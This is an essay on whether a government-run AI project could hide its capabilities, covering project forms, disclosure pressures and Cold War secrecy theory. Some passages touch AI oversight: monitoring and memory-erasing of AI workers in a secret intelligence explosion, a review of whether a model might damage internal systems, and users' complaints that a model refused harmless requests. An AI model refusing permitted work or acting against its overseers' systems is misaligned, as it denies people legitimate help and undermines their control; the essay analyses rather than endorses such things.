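# Could a government-run AI project keep its capabilities secret?

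## What a government-run AI project is, and what it would have to hide

In a government-run AI project, a state directs and pays for the development of AI, whether it owns the developer or controls it by contract or by law. Officials decide what to build, who may work on it and who may learn the results. Buying software, such as a chatbot subscription for a ministry, does not count.

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI systems today. They train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. The companies publish test scores and sell access, partly to attract customers and investors. Outsiders therefore have a fairly good idea of the public frontier, the most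 capable AI whose abilities the public knows about at a given time.

A government-run AI project would get its money from appropriations, which a legislature grants for stated purposes. It would have no products to launch or share price to support, so it might be able to keep quiet about what it had built. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs. How well that comparison holds depends on the kind of project, because people use "nationalization" for very different arrangements.

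### Four forms of project

The most ambitious form is a single national project. The state merges the leading developers, or takes over their researchers and chips, and puts them under one chain of command at sites it guards. It could do this through nationalization in the strict sense, which means taking ownership or full control of a private developer. A state with enough money could also build the project from scratch.

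A private developer under state direction keeps its name, its payroll and perhaps its shareholders, while officials set its goals and control what it can release. Arms makers already work this way. The public knows the company exists and usually knows that it has government contracts, but what it delivers may be classified.

A company can also have a classified branch. Employees with security clearances work on a closed network to develop a model that their colleagues never see, while the rest of the company goes on selling products. This form relies on compartmentalization, which means each worker knows only what the job requires. It has the best cover of the four because the company's ordinary business provides an innocent explanation for most of the chips it buys and the researchers it hires.

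Finally, an agency can adapt an existing model by training a commercial or freely downloadable one further on secret data and connecting it to secret systems. American policy now favors this approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, instructs the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may customize or develop AI internally where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. An agency can hide a good deal about how it uses an adapted model. It can hide less about the model's general ability, because anyone who knows what the base model can do can treat that as a minimum.

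Government ownership of an AI company doesn't determine whether its work is secret. A government could own half of the company and let it publish as before, or own no shares and classify everything it does.

### Four secrets, four audiences

"Keeping the project secret" can mean at least four things, and they differ in what an outsider gains when the secret fails.

| Secret | What stays hidden | What an outsider gains by learning it |
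|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there is a project at all | A reason to go looking for its sites, staff and spending |
| Feasibility | That developers can reach a given capability | Confidence that money spent on the same goal will not go to waste |
| Level | How capable the project's best system is now | A measure of who is ahead, and by how much |
| Method | How the project reached the capability, including algorithms and training data | A shortcut to building the same thing |

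Someone who steals a model's weights can run it and measure its capabilities directly, without learning how it was trained.

OpenAI's work on reasoning models, though not a government project, shows how a project's existence, feasibility, level of capability and method can become public at different times. In November 2023 Reuters reported that the company had an internal project called Q*, which some of its staff thought might be a breakthrough. The project's existence was now public, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how good the system was. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and published its scores in mathematics and programming. This showed that the approach was feasible and revealed most of what the system could do. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward,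 but withheld the details of its method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable scores, and described how it had trained it. OpenAI's method had stayed exclusive for about four months after the announcement of o1. DeepSeek's engineers might have succeeded anyway, but knowing that the approach worked must have helped.

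Each of these secrets is also kept from a particular group. The four groups that matter here are the public, the legislature, other developers and rival states, and they learn things at different times. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump, in an executive order of June 2, 2026, asked AI companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Submission is voluntary, but when a company complies, some officials can know how capable a model is up to a month before the public and the company's competitors do.

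A project is hard to hide from the legislature, which has to approve its funding. The United States handles this with classified budgets, whose purposes and often amounts only cleared officials and legislators can see. A handful of committee members might therefore know about a project that is hidden from the several hundred other legislators who vote on the total budget.

A project would mostly need to hide feasibility and method from other developers, who are best placed to act on a hint. Rival states want everything in the table, and have intelligence services to get it. The United States likewise wants to know about other countries' projects. In his June memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technology. An amendment proposed the same month in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set up a cell in the Pentagon's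 digital and AI office to monitor China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. American planners should assume that someone in Beijing has drafted a similar proposal. The amendment also calls for strategies to protect model weights and the "core insights" behind advanced systems from well-resourced adversaries, so its drafters focused more on protecting method than on hiding a project's existence.

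Rivals might get in through the project's own hardware. Much of the hardware supply chain runs through China, and AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a secure national project would need, warns that a project built from existing parts could have Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

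Four secrets and four audiences make sixteen separate questions, and anyone judging a particular project should decide early which ones matter. Over the same two years, a government could hide a program's existence from newspaper readers but not its capability level from China, or hide the level from China even though the public knows the program exists.

### Who has proposed such a project

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to decide military contests, and argues that no state would leave it to a startup. In his view, a private firm could not keep the weights from a determined Chinese espionage effort, no chief executive should command that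 much power, and competing companies would be tempted to race past safety problems that a government could slow down to address.

Aschenbrenner mostly describes the second of the forms above, a developer under state direction, scaled up until it resembles a consolidated project. He thinks the government could literally nationalize the AI laboratories, but would more likely form a joint venture with them and cloud providers, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily". A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, submit to extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and give up some of their freedom to leave.

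Aschenbrenner's plan calls for selective secrecy. He wants the weights and algorithms kept from rival states, but he also envisions Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies joining the project. The government could not get that funding through Congress, or negotiate with allies, and still deny that the project existed.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, brought the idea closer to official policy in November 2024. Its leading recommendation that year was for Congress to establish and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so it too seems to have envisioned the government directing companies through contracts more than owning them. Because the recommendation was in a public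 report, China would have known about the program before it began if Congress had acted on it.

The calls for nationalization that appeared in 2026 were made for other reasons. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders argued in The Guardian that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies prove financially unviable. According to a Ukrainian summary in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), they reason that models are expensive to develop and go out of date within months, while Chinese open models may be only months behind, so the business could fail even though the laboratories remain valuable to society. They argue that the laboratories could develop AI as a public good under state control. On October 30 the journalist Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likened AI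 to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

These writers want a government to own AI so that the public has more say over it, and the public could hardly have a say over systems whose abilities it did not know. A nationalized developer run as Schneier and Sanders propose would have less reason than a defense contractor to hide how capable its AI is. That could change under a later administration, and nothing about state ownership would prevent it.

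### The case that Washington will never need one

Despite these proposals, some predict that the American government will never run a laboratory and will get what it wants from AI companies one policy lever at a time. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization" in 2024. They thought outright nationalization unlikely and expected officials to combine levers as national security concerns grew, each giving them a little more control.

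Much of what has happened since suggests that the government is not about to take over a laboratory. The Commerce Department reviews frontier models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, the reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scott Kupor, one of the officials now in charge of AI policy, told Curi that a fixed regulatory scheme could have unintended consequences, and suggested that different federal agencies might each end up regulating part of the field. Other officials, including the Pentagon's Emil Michael, are wary of anything that might slow the companies down.

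Some people also oppose a government-run project on principle. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on similar grounds of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. His argument is about what the government ought to do, but it is also some guide to what the government will do, because many US officials agree with it.

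The two sides disagree most sharply about security. Aschenbrenner argues that only the state can protect model weights from a major intelligence service, and that this alone requires a government project. But the government can help protect weights without running the project. Trump's June memorandum orders partnerships with "willing" companies in which the government may share intelligence on threats, help vet personnel, test defenses and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centers. If that help is sufficient, the strongest reason for a national project no longer applies. If a rival state steals a leading model anyway, Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project will look much more plausible, since his essay expects roughly that kind of event to trigger one.

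This difference matters a lot for secrecy, because a company that the government influences in a dozen separate ways still has customers and investors, and so still has reasons to show what its systems can do.

### What exists in December 2026

Several American government efforts look at first glance like a national AI project. We need to check the documents that set them up to see whether any of them trains a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current ability.

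The Genesis Mission comes nearest to such a project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put Energy Secretary Chris Wright in charge of carrying it out. According to Tech Policy Press, the order calls for an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing. The platform is to provide "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks within a particular field of science. The order's priorities include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. The government therefore intends to develop its own models under the Genesis Mission, but the order describes scientific tools rather than a general system to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

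The June memorandum leaves more room for a government-run project. It allows agencies to develop AI internally and requires a roadmap for computing that should include new high-security facilities "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These facilities could train a frontier model or simply run commercial ones on secret data, and the text does not specify which. The memorandum also extends the Genesis Mission to national security work. A classified annex was due within 90 days, in early September. Trump's order for the annex is public, but only cleared readers may know what the annex contains.

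One instruction in the White House memorandum is evidence against a hidden lead. Trump told the defense and intelligence agencies to speed up their purchasing from multiple vendors to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The official position in mid-2026 was therefore that national security staff had worse AI than the public. That would be an odd thing to write if some agency already had a secret model better than any public one, although the drafters might not have known about it. None of the published documents orders anyone to train a frontier model, but a classified one might.

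The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a model that already existed. FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* recounts that Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the White House later ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The June memorandum reads in part like a response. It directs agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agency heads are to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. This is a fairly forceful form of state direction by contract. Working with a private company also made secrecy harder, because the company could object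 in public. Anthropic did, so anyone who followed the dispute learned which uses of the technology were in contention.

Buntz describes the proposals for government stakes in AI companies as plans to share in the companies' wealth. On June 5 Trump told reporters that officials would "look into" having the companies give the American public an ownership share, and Reuters, citing the news outlet NOTUS, reported preliminary talks about the government buying shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one version, under which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund; Anthropic was not taking part. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders went further, with a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None of these plans would by itself move researchers or chips into government service. Owning shares in a developer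 also gives a government an interest in the developer's sales, and therefore a reason to want the developer's products seen.

The newest body is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult everyone from AI companies to religious organizations, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The group adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules, and Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which laboratories give the government early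 warning of breaches, hacks and other problems (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

A government needs advice, coordination and incident reports when other people build the models. If the reporting system works, officials will learn more about what private systems can do, including some things the public does not hear. Clayton's group has 120 days from the adoption of its charter, or until about February 12, 2027. Kupor told Curi in October that it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

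## List the reasons to reveal that customers and investors create

AI companies have to persuade customers to buy and investors to pay for the next round of chips, and the easiest way to persuade either is to show what a model can do. Companies also disclose some things because the law requires it, but the six channels of disclosure below come from the market. If government funding replaced sales and investment, some of these channels would close and others would hardly change.

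| Channel | What it mostly gives away | What appropriations do to the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Existence, feasibility and level | Remove it |
| Raising money | Existence and some of the level | Weaken it |
| Going public | Existence, spending and plans | Remove it for the project, but not for its suppliers |
| Publishing test scores | Feasibility and level | Remove it |
| Attracting researchers | Feasibility, level and some of the method | Leave it in place |
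| Answering a competitor's launch | Existence and level, sooner than planned | Weaken it |

### What each channel gives away

Selling access reveals the most about a model's capabilities. Anyone with an account can test the model, so competitors and foreign governments can measure its capabilities within hours of launch. They can also train their own models on its answers, which gives them some of the benefit of the developer's methods without knowing those methods. Some customers see a model's capabilities before launch. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed in March that Anthropic had a new model called Claude Mythos, which "early access customers" were already trying. The company was also planning a retreat at an English manor where the heads of large European companies would experience unreleased Claude capabilities.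 An agency funded by appropriations has no customers to attract, and although it still has users, it can choose them and require security clearances.

A company could raise money by disclosing how good its models are only to investors who sign confidentiality agreements, but in practice that can still be a lot of people. Ten firms led or co-led the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in May (Nolan, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, 2026). One of them was GIC, which invests the reserves of Singapore's government. A government project needs to convince only a few legislators with clearances, though it still has to show them that the money is producing results.

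A company that lists on the stock market has to publish its accounts. Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked in September, and *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) described what it costs to build frontier AI. The full version followed in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and a business plan built around "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. A rival government would like to know both, but it could not work out from them how capable Anthropic's best model is. OpenAI also filed a draft confidentially, but announced the filing itself because it expected a leak, according to Fortune's *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026).

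A government project wouldn't issue a prospectus, but its suppliers might, and their filings could reveal what it buys. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's purchases through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, records Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to see because those companies report them only as part of much bigger totals. A government could therefore hide a purchase more easily by buying from the largest cloud companies.

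Companies publish test scores because buyers compare them. Scores reveal how capable a model is more precisely than anything except access to the model, and competitors also learn from a record score that such performance is possible. A government project would run much the same tests to learn what it had built, but it would keep the results secret. It would lose very little by doing so, as long as the officials who fund it trust scores that no outsider has checked.

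Government funding would do less to remove the need for publicity in recruiting. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on whether an AI company could hide a period of extremely fast progress, lists hiring among the likely reasons that companies build in public. Good researchers can earn a decent salary almost anywhere, but a job at a well-known company also brings status, and people are more likely to look for jobs at companies they have heard of. Many researchers also want to publish, which can reveal a company's methods. A legislature can fund higher salaries, but researchers can't gain status from a job among people who aren't allowed to know about it. The pressure to recruit publicly would ease mainly if the state took over a developer along with its staff.

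Competitors also give companies a reason to release models. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the company's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability or any other developer did, arguing that it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison 2026). GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so the release would not have revealed OpenAI's most advanced capabilities. The email became public only through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and other companies whose founders fall out could be exposed in the same way.

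Investors compare companies too. PitchBook (2026) expected Anthropic's disclosed profit margin to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares, so one company's filing puts pressure on the other to look better. An agency cannot lose customers as a company can, but it can lose its budget if legislators notice that an ordinary subscription gets them better AI. It then has to show them what its own AI can do, though it can do so in private.

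### What Anthropic gained by announcing Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos but refused to put it on general sale, so the case helps separate the wish to sell a model from other reasons to talk about it.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, according to its system card (the developer's account of a model's tests and risks). Mythos stayed out of the press for 30 days. Then Fortune learned of a draft blog post about it in a store of close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search. The company's publishing software made uploads public by default, and someone had not changed the setting. Five days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding product, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s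 source code* (2026). A government agency could also expose documents by mistake, but it would not have been drafting a launch announcement.

Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), came on April 7. The company gave Mythos to eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

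Anthropic published examples, test scores and the system card, its first for a model that it was not selling generally. Any reader could learn that Mythos existed and roughly what it could do. Google, which develops competing models, was among the partners and could try it directly. But the system card would not help a competitor much with the method, because it describes the training data only as a mix of material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

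Investors seem to have been impressed by Mythos. About a week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported offers at more than double Anthropic's February valuation, and the May round valued the company at $965 billion. Mythos does not explain the whole rise. Annualized revenue grew from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May, and Nolan also points to rapid growth in consumer users and the spread of Claude Code among businesses. A company growing that fast would have had large offers even if it had kept Mythos secret.

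The political gain is easier to trace. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reported that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute, and that the label hurt the company's standing with business customers. Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An American official complained to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was working. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that agencies started testing the model despite the dispute.

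Most of these benefits would have mattered little to an agency. It has no share price, and it can make its case to the White House in a private briefing. The defensive gain would still matter, because an agency responsible for protecting American networks would also want those flaws fixed, and only the people who maintain the software can fix them. It could report the flaws without saying what had found them, though thousands of reports within a few weeks would be hard to explain.

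Anthropic did plan to make money from the model. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). That was five times the price of Opus 4.8, the model it sold to the public in May. On June 9 it released a version called Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

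### What OpenAI gained from a geometry proof

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture about points on a plane. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*. The model constructed, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with a δ this small, the gap between the new arrangements and the limit Erdős proposed grows without end as points are added.

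OpenAI kept the model private and published the proof, along with an abridged version of the model's reasoning and a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had also shown the result to several mathematicians in advance and published their reactions. This demonstrated the model's ability convincingly without giving anyone access to it. But OpenAI also gave competitors a clue about its method when it wrote that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. That would be useful to a competitor deciding whether to build a specialized mathematics system.

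OpenAI had nothing new to sell that day. It gained the admiration of mathematicians, which must help with recruiting, and it may also have impressed investors. It filed its confidential draft prospectus two days later, according to investingLive (2026). Good news helps a company that is about to ask the public for money, though the timing could be a coincidence, since a prospectus and a proof both take a while to check. OpenAI also tied the result to its longer-term goal of automating research, "most importantly AI research itself", and investors are putting in money partly because they expect this to happen.

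An agency would have gained almost none of this. Mathematicians with security clearances could have checked the proof and filed it away, and since the result has no obvious practical use, nobody outside would have had a reason to look for it. The public would have kept underestimating what AI could do.

Neither company was offering its model for general sale when it announced what the model could do, so even companies must have other reasons to reveal capabilities besides selling access.

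### Companies keep secrets too

Companies also keep some things secret, and governments are not entirely closed. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and the public waited another nine weeks to use a model of its class. OpenAI's mathematical model was internal. When OpenAI announced its draft prospectus in June, it warned that a listing might be some way off because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026)).

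Delaying a model's release costs a company money. By September, Anthropic listed the newer Mythos 5.1 at 60% below the price of Mythos Preview, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A developer that holds back a model for five months may have to sell the same ability for less than half as much. It will hold the model back only if using it internally is worth more than selling it.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a future in which that becomes true. Its author expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they overtake people in every important field, perhaps within months. The author grants that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, but thinks this could change once a model can do the work of a good researcher, because a company would rather use such a model itself than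 sell access to it. The company would also have reason to fear that publicity might lead another state to steal the model and catch up, competitors to race harder, or its own government to shut it down or nationalize it. The author rates a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

The essay lists five objections. Training may need contact with customers. Foreign spies would probably find out anyway, which gives a government less reason to insist on secrecy. Employees leak, especially when the secret is big and many people know it. The data centers are enormous. Raising capital is also easier in public.

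The author takes these reasons seriously but thinks a company could get around them. AI workers could replace many of the employees who might talk, and a company can monitor AI workers completely and erase their memories. The company could keep selling weaker models for income. Its data centers would look the same from outside whether they were serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers internally, and most of the construction would be finished before the explosion began.

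One reader replied that the evidence so far counts against secrecy, and doubted that capabilities would jump. The author answered that progress could feel smooth inside a company and sudden outside it if the company kept to its usual release schedule while its internal work sped up. This seems right, and no one would have to plan a deception. The gap between the best public model and the best internal one would widen because the company would make more progress in the same three months.

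The objection about capital has weakened considerably since 2025. The author guessed that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and pointed out that private investors had funded projects like the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in current money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. The company has promised to pay suppliers several times that amount, but it could start a project at the top of the author's range without asking new investors for money.

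A government project would have no customers, and it is harder to settle whether training needs them. The Mythos system card does not list customer conversations among the training data, though "private datasets" could include chats from users who allow it. Anthropic also hires people through data platforms to compare answers and try to make its models misbehave, but an agency could use cleared staff for that. In its contract for schools, Anthropic agrees not to train on what those customers type, though it may use feedback they choose to give. At least some customers therefore pay without supplying much training data.

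Customers are probably more useful for finding faults. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, its own tests showed improvements over the previous version, but Andon Labs, an outside tester, found that the new model did worse on some business tasks, and users complained that it refused harmless requests. The developer of a secret model would hear fewer such complaints and might overestimate the model. A classified branch of a company would have this problem least, because it could learn from the faults that the company's ordinary customers find.

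Nobody has measured how much of the pressure to reveal is commercial, but a fair guess is that sales, investment and competition between companies account for about two thirds of what outsiders learn about how capable private AI is. Most of the rest comes from recruiting, scientific credit, political standing and the wish to get software fixed, all of which could also motivate a government agency. Commercial pressure accounts for almost none of what outsiders learn about methods, because companies already hide their methods from each other as well as they can. A government that took over a company could do little more to protect those methods except provide better guards.

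The two thirds would disappear only from a project with no customers and no shareholders, such as a single national project or one that an agency built from scratch. Executives of a private developer under state direction would still be tempted to hint to shareholders about work they could not describe.

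## List the reasons to reveal that governments have of their own

Officials who run a government project may want to show off what it has built to deter rivals, reassure allies, defend budgets or win elections, even though they have no shareholders to impress. Governments also have reasons for secrecy that companies mostly lack, such as planning a surprise attack or spying on a rival's networks.

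### Elections, budgets and prestige

On August 22, 1980, during a presidential campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, which makes aircraft very hard to detect on radar. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) recounts that the news shocked the program's own managers. Brown spoke up partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, was also about two years from deployment, and its budget would soon be hard to hide. Ronald Reagan's team accused Carter's of using the secret for political gain. Once in office, the Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117, which had been in service for five years.

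An administration that had secretly built the world's best AI would be tempted, like Brown, to reveal its secret in any election year, especially if its opponents were accusing it of falling behind China.

The need for funding is a steadier reason to reveal capabilities. Mahnken observes that the officials who develop and buy weapons want to show that their programs work, to keep their funding, while security officers want to show nothing. Only someone as senior as the defense secretary can weigh the two. When members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using classification to shield the B-2 stealth bomber from scrutiny, the Air Force released a fact sheet in June 1986 that included the program's overall cost. That figure revealed little about how the aircraft performed, but an AI project would give away more by disclosing its cost, because spending on computing is a rough guide to how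 capable a model is.

Agencies also compete with each other. The Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could each claim that they should run an American project, and they can argue about it in the Super Intelligence Force. An agency that hides its work too well may lose that argument. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the secret weapons in play. The organizers ask them to trust that the weapons exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Commanders are unlikely to plan around something they have never seen, or to fight for its funding. The agency therefore has a reason to clear more people, which raises the risk of a leak.

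A government may also want to reveal its capabilities to its allies. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, argues that states side with likely winners, so a government that looks strong keeps its partners more easily. Officials can brief allied governments privately, but then several more intelligence services know about the project.

A government gains no prestige from a project while it stays secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want a national AI program modeled on the Apollo program, whose openness won the United States admiration abroad and drew students into science and engineering. A hidden project could win admiration only once it was revealed, as the Manhattan Project did when the government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how the bomb was made.

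For years, China's leaders hid new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response. But in 2015 they paraded an anti-ship ballistic missile in public for the first time, and in 2019 they paraded a range of new systems. They might also choose to reveal what a Chinese AI project can do.

### When revealing a weapon pays

George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows about it can start working on a defense.

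The best-known theory of this trade-off is in Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2020). It covers "clandestine capabilities", which lose much of their military value once an enemy knows about them, usually because the enemy can then fix the weakness they exploit. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long agree that secrecy is often best, but argue that revealing them can benefit a state during a long peacetime rivalry. In their theory, the choice depends mainly on how unique the capability is and how well the rival is likely to respond.

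In symbols, revealing pays when the expected coercive gain is larger than the expected loss to countermeasures:

*b* × *D* > *q* × (1 − *r*) × *M*

*D* is what the state gains if the rival believes in the capability and changes its behavior, and *b* is the chance that the rival believes in it. *M* is the capability's military value, adjusted for the likelihood of war. *q* is the chance that revealing the capability leads the rival to an effective countermeasure, and *r* is the share of *M* that the state could replace by other means. A long peace favors revealing, because *M* is small when war is unlikely, while the state can gain *D* year after year.

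Suppose *D* is 40, *b* is 0.5 and *M* is 100. These numbers are invented. The expected gain from revealing is 20 in every row of the table.

| Capability | *q* | *r* | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret software flaw that disables a rival's missiles | 0.9 | 0.2 | 72 | Conceal |
| An AI system that plans military supply far faster than any human staff | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8 | Reveal |
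| The same software flaw, when the state knows of many others | 0.9 | 0.8 | 18 | Reveal |

The rival can repair the flaw in days, so the state loses far more than it gains by revealing it. The planning system doesn't depend on a mistake that the rival can fix, so the state loses fairly little by boasting about it. With *r* at 0.2, the choice changes when *q* reaches 25%.

The last row matters most for AI. An agency with a model like Anthropic's Mythos could reveal a few software flaws to back up a claim without losing much. It would have more reason to protect the model than any single flaw.

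For an AI project, the theory should be adjusted so that *q* includes the chance that a rival catches up sooner because it has learned what is possible. This matters because the main way to counter a very capable model is to build or steal another one. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, discusses the risk that technology spreads.

### What happened in the Cold War

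Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking them but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans took years to recover some of their lost tracking ability. Later the government was less discreet. According to the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), a reasonable analyst reading official American statements since 1970 would have concluded that the submarines were targets. Officials could make such statements without explaining how the United States found the submarines.

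The abstract of *Conceal or Reveal* reports that the submarine case confirms both of the theory's predictions. This is useful support, but it is only one case, chosen by the people who proposed the theory. The spy ring also shows that a government can't always choose whether to conceal or reveal a capability.

Their shorter examples support the same conclusion. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, and the Americans said nothing. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The administration had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the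 slow Soviet air defense bureaucracy.

Stealth also fits the theory, though Brown's reasons for revealing it mostly don't. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade. The United States apparently also fed the Soviets false details about how stealth worked, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. *q* was therefore low. But Brown announced stealth in 1980 with an election and a budget in mind, and the inequality includes neither. A forecaster who assumes that officials weigh only deterrence against countermeasures will underestimate how often they reveal capabilities.

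Officials also exaggerate. In 1955 the Soviet air force staged a flyover that made its small fleet of Bison bombers look much larger. In 1984, after three failed tests of a missile interceptor, the Pentagon illuminated the target to help the interceptor find it and reported a success. Rivals know about such tricks, so claiming to have superb AI without evidence would not deter them much.

An AI project can get around this more easily than a weapons program. Holmes suggests revealing what a system can do while hiding the technical details, and AI is unusually well suited to that. A government could publish a mathematical proof its AI had produced, as OpenAI did, and the only important thing others would learn is that AI can produce such a proof.

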